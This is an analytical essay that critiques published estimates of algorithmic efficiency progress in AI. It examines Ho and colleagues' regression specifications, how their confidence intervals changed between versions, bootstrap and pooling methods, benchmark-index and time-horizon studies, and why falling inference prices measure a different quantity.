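Ho and colleagues can still prefer specification 7 because it is simpler, but they can't say that cross-validation favours one pair of exponents for all designs. This matters for the headline result because, with two sets of exponents, the same yearly coefficients imply two doubling times, one for transformers and one for all other designs.

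The lower error doesn't prove that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Specification 13 measures size relative to the smallest values in the dataset and has no separate constant for transformers, so it predicts the same loss for both architectures at the smallest size. Any advantage has to come from the exponents. Specification 13 would therefore fit better than a specification that ignores architecture even if transformers were better by the same factor at every scale. Testing whether the advantage grows would require adding a constant for transformers and checking whether separate exponents still improve the fit. Ho and colleagues don't report this comparison or the exponents estimated for specification 13.

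They give two reasons for thinking that changes in exponents over time were negligible. Specification 14 did about as badly as having no progress at all, and the coefficients for the change were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.01. Both results may come from how they wrote the formula. It makes the parameter exponent

α_param + α_rate × ln Y

where Y is the year. Taken literally, ln Y rises by only 0.0055 between 2012 and 2023. Raising the exponent by 0.01 over that period would take an α_rate of about 1.8, and α_param would have to be about −14 to compensate. Regularization penalizes large coefficients, so it would all but rule this out. The errors fit this explanation. Without regularization, specification 14 does much better than having no progress, but at δ = 0.001 the difference nearly vanishes.

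Even without regularization, the model in which only the exponents change predicts worse than the preferred model, which assumes steady yearly progress. But the test was too weak to rule out changes in the exponents.

### The transformer's compute-equivalent gain

Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution directly. They added a separate factor for transformers to their preferred model, which lowers the loss of every transformer by 5.4%. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute another design would need to make up that difference. The median estimate was 9.6×, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 34.5×. The median gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Three of the other specifications gave notably larger gains.

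The 9.6× gain applies to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, the gain was 8.4×, so a thousandfold increase in compute raised it by only 14%. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, the same increase in compute would raise the gain about 15-fold.

Ho and colleagues' formula barely allows the gain to grow with scale, so this isn't really a disagreement between two measurements. A 5.4% reduction at every scale is equivalent to slightly more compute in larger runs, where extra compute helps less, and this accounts for the small rise. The 9.6× is best read as an average advantage over the models in the dataset, nearly all of which used far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

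*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares its estimate for 2017, about 77×, with a 60-fold gain that it attributes to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues were citing Hernandez and Brown, who found that a transformer needed 61 times less compute for translation than a 2014 system. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is much lower than the experimental one, and it is hard to say how much of the gap arises because their regression attributes some of the transformer's benefit to release date.

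### The rate depends on where and how often you measure

If savings grow with compute, a rate of progress must be stated for a particular scale of compute. The next table applies the MIT experiments to the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, and every row includes the factor of two for mixture-of-experts models.

| Compute of the new model | Saving compared with an LSTM | Gain per year | Doubling time |
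|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 16× | 1.3× | 33 months |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 58× | 1.4× | 23 months |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 3,360× | 2.1× | 11 months |

The methods are the same in each row. A university group that trained small models throughout the period would have seen progress about a third as fast as a company near the frontier did.

The estimated saving also depends on which model's compute is fixed. Using the rounded exponents, a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 4,500 times as much compute. But an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP uses only about 430 times as much compute as the transformer that matches it. If the saving were the same at every scale, these two ratios would be equal.

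The choice of the older method used for comparison can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of an AI company measuring its own progress. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3×. If the company instead tests its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the gain is 2.5×. The 2.5× figure is the right one for predicting progress when compute stays fixed.

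The difference shrinks if the company measures more often, because compute has less time to grow between comparisons. Suppose compute grows 4.1-fold a year and a new design has the same advantage in exponents that the transformer had. Comparing yearly would overstate the saving at fixed compute by 73%, but comparing every three months would overstate it by only 15%. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months. If so, their internal estimates are only slightly too high for this purpose.

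Ho and colleagues' regression fits one set of exponents to eleven years of models and doesn't update its point of comparison in this way, so the switch to transformers that began in 2017 could still be adding to the measured rate in 2023.

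## What do the published confidence intervals cover, and why did they widen?

Ho and colleagues have published two confidence intervals for their eight-month doubling time. The abstract of their March 2024 preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version kept the eight-month estimate but gave a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. Their summary on Epoch AI's website still gave the older range in May 2026, and the conference's poster page also has the older abstract.

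### What changed between the versions

Both versions give an interval for the preferred model and a wider one that pools several specifications. The paper labels some of the confidence levels inconsistently, so the levels given below for the conference version are the most plausible reading.

| Estimate | Median | Interval | Level | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred model | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 | 95% | 1.8× to 6.3× |
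| Preprint, pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 | 95% | 1.6× to 256× |
| Conference, preferred model | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 | 90% | 2.1× to 12× |
| Conference, preferred model | 6.1 months | 2.4 to 14.8 | 95% | 1.8× to 32× |
| Conference, pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 | 90% | 1.4× to 133× |
| Conference, pooled | 7.5 months | 0.9 to 24.6 | 95% | 1.4× to 10,000× |

The preprint's abstract quotes the preferred model's interval of 5 to 14 months, while the later abstract quotes a pooled interval of 2 to 22 months. Much of the apparent widening comes from this switch, since the preprint's pooled interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months. When both versions are compared at the 95% level, the slow end of the preferred model's interval hardly moved, but the fast end fell from 4.5 months to 2.4, equivalent to a change from 6.3× to 32× per year.

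Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. The first is that they reviewed the data again and corrected the errors they found. Only this reason can explain why the preferred model's median fell from 8.4 months to 6.1, because the second concerns pooling. The published coefficients show that the drop came from the data exponent, β_data, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030. Changing only this exponent in the preprint's formula shortens the calculated doubling time from 8.7 months to 6.6, the same result as using all the new coefficients. The standard error of β_data stayed at about 0.01, so the exponent became less certain relative to its size, which probably helps to explain the wider interval.

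Ho and colleagues say that the corrections changed the results by much less than the uncertainty they had already reported. That is true of the change in doubling time from 8.4 to 6.1 months, but the difference becomes large when it compounds. Over nine years, the first gives a gain of about 7,400× and the second about 210,000×.

The corrections also changed which specifications predicted best. Specification 7 had the second-lowest error of the fifteen candidates in the preprint, almost tied for the lowest, but it has only the eleventh-lowest in the conference version. Specification 18, which uses only total compute, had an error of 0.72 in the preprint and 0.055 after the corrections. These changes explain two puzzling claims in the conference version that were true of the preprint's numbers. One is that specification 18 predicts far worse than the others, and the other is that specification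 7 beats the specifications with changing exponents.

The intervals also widened because the pooling method changed. The preprint pooled the ten combinations of specification and regularization strength (δ) that did best in cross-validation. Judging by the published errors, those ten included only five specifications, several of them repeated with different values of δ. The conference version pools thirteen specifications, each included once with its best δ, which better represents the disagreement between them.

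According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the interval widened because of updated data, and an error that Whitfill found in the paper's code didn't change the numbers very much.

The direct comparisons between models with similar scores agree less well with the regression in the conference version than in the preprint. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues' comparisons gave halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, and the regression's 8.4 months was within that range. The conference version has only Megatron-LM, now at 11.7 months, and ALiBi, at 16.6. Both are above the upper end of the preferred model's 90% interval. Ho and colleagues describe the direct comparisons as consistent with the regression, but only the pooled interval is wide enough to include both.

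### Which confidence level is right?

The conference version labels 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval in the main text and a 90% interval in an appendix. A footnote gives 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same pool and 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred model, but no confidence level for either.

The appendix on training data gives an interval of 2.6 to 14.8 months for the preferred model, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. The footnote's interval for that model is nearly identical, so it must also be a 95% interval. The footnote's interval for the pool, 0.9 to 24.6 months, is presumably a 95% interval too. That would make the narrower 1.7 to 22.5 months the 90% interval, as the abstract says.

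The wrong label in the main text is probably left over from the preprint, which used 95% throughout. The conference version's summary also still gives the preprint's interval for the transformer's gain, 3× to 46×, instead of the new one, 4.3× to 34.5×. The main chart's legend swaps the two medians, giving 6.1 months for the pool and 7.5 for the preferred model, the reverse of the text everywhere else.

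The same mislabelling appears in Epoch AI's newsletter, which lists the result as 3× per year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. A doubling time of 22 months gives 1.46× per year and one of 2 months gives exactly 64×, so this looks like the abstract's rounded 90% interval labelled as 95%. The rounding also matters, because a doubling time of 1.7 months instead of 2 would raise the upper bound to 133× per year.

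### How resampling makes an interval

The intervals for the preferred model come from the bootstrap, which works like this:

1. Draw models at random from the dataset until the resample is as large as the original. Each draw is from the full dataset, so some models appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the ten coefficients of equation 8 to the resample.
3. Calculate a doubling time from the two exponents and the two yearly coefficients.
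4. Repeat this 100 times and sort the 100 doubling times.
5. Take the middle of the list as the median. For a 90% interval, cut off the lowest five values and the highest five. For a 95% interval, cut off two or three at each end.

A hundred resamples are enough for a rough median but not for precise limits. About five should fall below the true 5th percentile, but the count will typically be off by about two, so the reported limit could easily be the 3rd percentile or the 7th. The limits of a 95% interval depend on even fewer values. This imprecision may be why the same lower limit appears as 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another. Resampling models individually treats models from the same paper as independent, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

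The doubling time for effective compute depends on α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data, not on the plain sum of the two yearly coefficients. Ho and colleagues' statement that the doubling time is always positive can therefore be true even though the plain sum was negative in 5.1% of resamples in a separate run of 1,000. For example, if α_year is −0.05 and β_year is 0.04, their sum is negative, but the published exponents of 0.083 and 0.030 give a rate of −0.60 + 1.33 = 0.73 per year, which is still fast progress.

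### What pooling adds

A single specification's interval takes its formula for granted. To allow for doubt about the formula, Ho and colleagues put the doubling times from thirteen specifications into one list and read the percentiles from that. The variance of such a list has two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within specifications + variance between their means

The second part is what the preferred model's interval leaves out.

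Every specification counts equally, however well it predicts. If each contributed 100 resamples, the list has 1,300 values, and the slowest 5% contains 65. One specification could supply all 65 and so determine the upper limit.

The pooled median of 7.5 months summarizes the results of several specifications rather than coming from any one fit. If one formula gave doubling times of 4 to 6 months and another gave 14 to 16, the pooled median would be around 10 months, which is outside both ranges. The real specifications overlap much more than this.

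The pool also lacks the usual guarantee of a confidence interval, because its thirteen specifications are variations on one formula that the same team thought worth trying, not a random sample of possible formulas. The paper leaves specification 2 out of the pool without explanation, though it does explain why specification 14 is missing. The range of 2 to 22 months is better read as the range of answers that these formulas and this dataset support.

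The preferred model also differs slightly from specification 7 in the pool. According to an appendix, the preferred model uses a δ of 0.0025. The pool uses whichever value predicts best. In the preprint, 0.0025 gave specification 7 its lowest error, but after the corrections it gives the highest error of the six values. The differences in error are small, so this probably matters little.

### A choice that the intervals leave out

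All thirteen specifications count only the distinct tokens in the training data. Ho and colleagues also tested alternatives on the preferred model that count repeated passes, either in full ("tokens seen") or with less weight for later passes ("diminishing returns"). They reduced the weight because other researchers had found that the benefit of repeating data drops sharply after about four passes.

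The table gives medians and 95% intervals in months. "Imputed" means that Ho and colleagues assumed a single pass when a paper didn't report the number of passes, instead of leaving the model out.

| Definition of training data | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, imputed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
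| Diminishing returns | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns, imputed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

In the preprint, both imputed versions came close to the main estimate, and Ho and colleagues concluded that their results were robust to the definition. That conclusion is much harder to defend after the corrections. Two of the four alternative medians, 3.0 and 1.7 months, are below the preferred model's 90% interval. The median for the imputed version of tokens seen fell from 9.1 months to 1.7, far outside its earlier interval. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues call these estimates "highly noisy".

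Imputing one pass over the data when a paper doesn't report the number may be part of the reason. If two identical networks are each trained for 40 passes over a million tokens, but only one paper reports the number of passes, the regression records 40 million tokens for one and a million for the other, with the same loss. Data then seem to matter less than they do, so β_data comes out too low and the doubling time too short. Giving repeated passes less weight shrinks the error, which fits the more ordinary 5.8 months in the last row. But the preprint's estimate was 9.1 months under the same assumption, so imputation can't be the whole explanation.

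The two versions without imputation both change the definition and drop about 100 models. Ho and colleagues don't report an estimate for the smaller sample under the main definition, so some of the difference between 6.1 and 3.0 months could come from dropping those models.

Cross-validation doesn't help choose between the definitions. A version of specification 7 that counts passes, with imputation, had a lowest error of 0.0456, slightly better than the 0.0468 for specification 7 itself. Ho and colleagues kept dataset size for simplicity and say that a definition with diminishing returns would also be feasible. That's a reasonable choice, but the published intervals assume that definition and would extend further towards fast progress if they allowed for the others.

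### Negative doubling times

The lowest limit in the table, a doubling time of −7.3 months, would mean that methods are getting worse so quickly that a developer needs about three times as much compute each year to get the same result.

Negative values break the procedure for making an interval, because sorting by doubling time no longer sorts by speed. Here are five made-up resamples, from the slowest progress to the fastest:

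| Change in efficiency per year | Doubling time | Position when sorted by doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | −12 months | 2nd |
| 0.9× | −79 months | 1st |
| 1.1× | 87 months | 5th |
| 2× | 12 months | 4th |
| 16× | 3 months | 3rd |

The second and third rows both show that methods hardly changed, yet sorting by doubling time puts them at opposite ends of the list. The median is 1.1× per year when the rows are sorted by speed, but three months, or 16× per year, when they are sorted by doubling time.

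The same thing happens to the real interval of −7.3 to 20.2 months. Converted to yearly factors, its limits are 0.32× and 1.5×, but the median of 1.7 months becomes 133×, which is outside them. The median is also somewhat too fast, because every negative value sorts ahead of the fastest positive one.

Ho and colleagues conclude that this version shows no statistically significant improvement in efficiency. They're right, because efficiency fell in at least 2.5% of the resamples, so a 95% interval for the yearly rate of improvement would include zero. The upper end of that interval can't be calculated from the published numbers, since the shortest positive doubling times are somewhere in the middle of the sorted list of doubling times.

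The preprint's fit to non-transformer models had the same problem, with a central estimate of 8.8 months and a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. The main estimates don't have it because their published intervals are entirely positive, so the limits convert correctly into yearly factors.

### Errors that every resample shares

Resampling can only reveal errors that differ from model to model. If someone recorded the wrong parameter count for one model, some resamples include the mistake and others don't, so it adds to the spread of the estimates. An error that affects the whole dataset in the same direction is in every resample, so it doesn't add to the spread.

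Suppose that a fifth of the measured yearly gain came from papers gradually adopting more favourable ways of scoring. Correcting for this would lengthen the preferred model's doubling time from 6.1 months to 7.6 and move its 90% interval from 3.3–11.3 to about 4.1–14.1. The original interval gives no hint of the problem. In general,

expected squared error = variance + bias²

and the bootstrap estimates only the variance.

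Pooling the thirteen formulas captures slightly more of the uncertainty, because the formulas differ in some of their assumptions. But all of them use the same perplexity scores, leave out the irreducible loss, and assume that every developer has equally good methods at a given date. The last assumption causes the selection bias that Whitfill describes, which could shift the whole interval in either direction.

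### What 2 to 22 months means

Efficiency improves 64-fold each year if it doubles every 2 months, and by about 46% if it doubles every 22 months. A developer who wants to match an existing model using a tenth of its compute would wait about seven months at the faster rate, two years at the pooled median doubling time of 7.5 months, and six years at the slower rate.

Both abstracts describe progress as substantially faster than Moore's law, which has a doubling time of about two years. That description fit the preprint's upper limit of 14 months. The wider interval's upper limit of 22 months is only slightly faster than Moore's law, and the pooled 95% interval extends to 24.6 months. The central estimate is still about three times as fast as Moore's law.

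The fast end is much harder to believe than the slow end. Doubling every two months for nine years would multiply efficiency by about 2 × 10¹⁶, but Ho and colleagues never observe a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They say in a footnote that there is reason to doubt such fast rates and that they report them for transparency. The slow end has better support because the direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi, which don't rely on the formula, also point to slower progress.

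## Do regressions on newer models find the same rate?

The eight-month estimate, which comes from models released before 2024, corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 2.8× per year. Studies of newer models mostly give faster rates, from about 3.5× to 20× per year. But these studies measure something broader than pretraining, and much of the spread between them comes from uncertainty about how much models improve with extra compute.

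### From perplexity to a capability index

Perplexity is a poor measure for recent models because developers of leading models seldom publish it for the old test texts, and training a model to follow instructions changes the probabilities it assigns to ordinary writing. Exams and programming problems suit these models better, but the best models often reach top scores within a year or two, so no single test covers a long trend.

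In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got round this by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73%.

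Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so it doesn't build in a trend.

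Unlike perplexity, the index reflects gains from training after pretraining. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an estimate that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient on mathematics and science benchmarks. If a single tenfold gain applied to the whole index and occurred within a sample spanning two and a half years, it would contribute a factor of 2.5 per year. A measured rate of 6× per year would then leave 2.4× for everything else, slightly less than the rate implied by the eight-month estimate. The real contribution is unknown because developers publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining.

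Distillation can also make a model look as if it took little compute to train, so Ho and colleagues removed the models they knew to be distilled. Including them, which also added a fourth model family, lowered the estimate only from 6× to 5×. This suggests that known distillation doesn't explain the fast rate. Undisclosed distillation is harder to rule out. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI's o3, for example, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

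Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Capabilities were estimated to be 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison would miss any tuning that helps equally on both groups. It also measures the gap at only one time, so it can't show whether the gap is growing, which would bias the estimated rate of progress.

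A benchmark index can rank models reliably and still give the wrong rate of progress, which is a reason for caution here. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted index of AI prices, then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination (models may have seen the questions in training). The ranking of models hardly changed (0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), but the yearly change in the index moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6.

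### What three Llama families can tell us

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* bases its 6× estimate on a slope k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, taken from families of Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so the slope separates the effect of compute from that of better methods.

Ho and colleagues also tried two versions without this protection. One estimates k from all models with known compute and ignores release dates. The other is an ordinary least-squares regression, close in spirit to the 2024 one:

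C_m = k ln F_m + b(Y − Y₀)

F_m is training compute and Y is the release date. The regression gave a rate of 20× per year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. The table splits the yearly rise in capability for each version, assuming that compute quadruples every year. The slope in the first row is calculated from the published rate and b.

| How k was estimated | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Total | Efficiency gain |
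|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with release date | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 20× |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 6× |
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 2.7× |

All three versions describe almost the same trend, close to the 0.55 units per year measured directly. Because of the collinearity problem, which also occurs in real data, they divide that trend differently. The efficiency gain is exp(b/k), so a modest change in the division produces a sevenfold difference in the result.

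Ho and colleagues warn that better methods and more compute are probably so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell with least squares which contributed more. They still see some merit in the 20× estimate because they consider it broadly similar to their other results. The similarity is loose, since the interval of 7× to 40× excludes their own central estimate of 6×. The interval is narrow because it assumes the formula is correct, so it shouldn't be taken as a sign of greater precision.

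The family method has better logic but very little data. It uses twelve models, all from one company, and for the slope they amount to only three observations, because models that share a recipe also share its peculiarities. If we treat the three slopes (0.18, 0.20 and 0.12) as a random sample of training recipes, a 90% interval for the average slope runs from about 0.10 to 0.24. With the measured trend and compute quadrupling every year, that range implies efficiency gains from 2.5× to about 75× per year. Ho and colleagues' own range, which combines the results for the three families, is 1× to 50×. (Epoch AI's newsletter gives it as 2× to 50×.)

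The rate also depends on which models are used in the second step. The 6× describes the most capable models at each date. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the highest b, meaning the most capability for their compute, they got 9×, with estimates from 3× to 40×. Choosing models by highest b tends to favor those whose compute was underestimated, so the 9× may be too high.

### Comparisons without a formula

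One way to avoid relying on the slope is to find later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Ho and colleagues sorted models into overlapping capability bands, each 0.3 units wide. Within each band, they started with the first model to reach it and fitted a line through later models that used less compute than any earlier model in the band.

The ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× per year, with a median of 10×. Ho and colleagues consider this method quite unreliable. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10×, even though they share most of their range.

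The width of the bands is also a problem. With a slope of 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of six in compute, or a year of progress at their central rate. The model trained with the least compute in a band will tend to be near the bottom of that band, so some of the apparent reduction in compute comes from accepting a weaker model.

They also measured how fast capability rose among models with about the same compute. The median was 0.4 units per year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. This is somewhat above the 0.3 from the family method, and it doesn't require an estimate of k. Converting it to an efficiency gain means dividing by k, which brings back the uncertainty in k. For predicting how much better next year's model will be at the same compute, the capability rate is more useful than the efficiency gain and probably more trustworthy.

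The 2024 paper's direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi gave rates of 2.0× and 1.7× per year, much slower than the newer median of 10×. Neither set of comparisons uses a scaling law, so the scaling law can't explain the gap. Training after pretraining and the wide capability bands probably account for part of it. Progress may also have sped up, but two older models are too few to establish the earlier rate.

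### Task lengths as a measure of capability

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of 3.5× per year on time horizons published by METR, which tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1% more compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.454% (a slope of 0.454). METR had measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than usual, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

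Whitfill and colleagues point out that their result closely matches that of the 2024 regression. It is also fairly close to the 6× from the benchmark index, though partly by coincidence.

We can check this by putting both studies on one scale. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to exp(3.69 × C_m), so dividing Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454 by 3.69 converts it to Ho and colleagues' scale. The result is 0.123, close to the suspiciously low Llama 3.1 slope. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, which converts to 0.32 capability units per year instead of 0.55. The table combines each slope with each trend, using the compute growth of about 3.9× per year that Whitfill and colleagues' result implies.

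| Capability trend | Slope of 0.123 (task lengths) | Slope of 0.168 (benchmark index) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 units per year (task lengths) | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| 0.55 units per year (benchmark index) | 23× | 6.8× |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each study's own combination of slope and trend. Whitfill and colleagues found a lower slope, which raises the estimate, and a slower trend, which lowers it. These effects nearly cancel. The conversion is rough, but the other two cells differ by more than a factor of ten.

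The trends probably differ because they cover different periods. The main analysis of the benchmark index starts in 2023, and a search for a change in pace found that the trend rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year in April 2024. With a slope of 0.168 and compute quadrupling every year, those trends imply efficiency gains of about 2× per year before the change and 15× after it. These rates would fit both the slow direct comparisons from 2024 and the fast recent estimates.

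But the evidence for a sudden change is weak. When Ho and colleagues ran the same kind of search on artificial data with no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average. The calculation also treats the new gains as if they needed no extra compute, but reasoning models use a lot of it after pretraining.

### The revised index

Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and changed how it calculates the scores in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, by Barry with Emilia Álvarez (2026), describes the new approach. A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for each capability, with a probability attached, instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI expects this to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models.

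A change of units wouldn't affect the efficiency estimates. If every capability score doubled, k and b would also double, and their ratio would stay the same. Stretching only the top of the scale would matter more, because the slopes come from older Llama models and the trend depends on the newest ones. If a revision made the trend 10% steeper without changing the slope of 0.168, the implied efficiency gain would rise from about 6.6× to 9.2× per year.

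Perfect scores could cause this kind of stretching. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the revised index depends on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. In the original formula, no finite capability predicts a score of 100%, so someone has to replace it with a slightly lower number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a slope of 0.21 per ECI point for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that slope, treating a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% raises the capability implied by that one test by 11 points, though scores on other tests would dilute the effect.

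Better statistics also can't make up for missing data. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the team explained that compute figures are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones, and that it tests small models less consistently because it prioritizes the most capable ones. New small models are among the most useful for separating the effects of methods and compute, so this gap hurts efficiency estimates more than it hurts the index.

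### Do the estimates support one another?

Anson Ho surveyed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026 and found that they ranged from about 1.1× to 300× per year, including error bars. Ho's own best guess was 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho said it might change from day to day. This guess covers post-training as well as pretraining, so it doesn't directly contradict the eight-month estimate.

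| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity regression, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90% interval, labelled 95% in the newsletter) | 7.6 months |
| Task lengths | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95% interval) | 6.6 months |
| Benchmark index, Llama slopes | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) | 4.6 months |
| Benchmark index, direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× (across bands) | 3.6 months |
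| Benchmark index, least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× (95% interval) | 2.8 months |
| Ho's judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) | 3.6 months |

The agreement between methods that Ho finds reassuring is also weaker than the number of rows suggests, because three rows come from the same set of capability scores. The task-length study and the benchmark index both use Llama 3.1 to estimate a slope. Both also rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, as does Scher's median of 16× per year. If compute actually grew 5× per year instead of 4×, both slope-based estimates are 25% too high.

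The 2024 regression is more independent because it used different tests, mostly older and smaller models, and parameter counts and dataset sizes instead of compute estimates. Its agreement with the newer studies is therefore some evidence for the rate they found. The study of developers' "secret sauce" by Mertens and colleagues adds some support. It found a 7.5-fold gain common to all developers within two and a half years, although it too measured benchmark scores.

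Still, intervals this wide would almost always overlap. Rates of 2× and 35× per year both fall inside or at the edge of every range in the table except the one from least squares. The studies all found that methods improved quickly, but the overlap doesn't confirm their central estimates.

Ho also finds a rate of 10× a year hard to reconcile with how little some designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and other refinements, but Ho doubts that these could account for so large a gain. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by other models, and from methods whose benefit grows with scale. Better data would be real progress in a broad sense, but part of that progress would come from compute that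 someone else used.

### Why falling prices are a different quantity

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper are easy to confuse with efficiency rates. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13× per year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize that work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In their example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

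This is the cost of running a model, not of training it, and a developer can lower either by raising the other. According to the refitted scaling law, a model half the size of Chinchilla needs about 2.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss. Training it takes 30% more compute, but generating each token takes about half as much. A study of prices would therefore find a large improvement even though training had become less efficient.

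Prices also reflect cheaper chips and companies' profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75× per year when models first reach it, but only 4.7× per year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, which would make prices fall even if training methods didn't improve.

Estimates of how fast prices fall vary as much as the efficiency estimates do. An earlier study by Epoch AI found price declines of 9× to 900× per year, depending on the level of performance. Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 to 2026, or about 2×. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.
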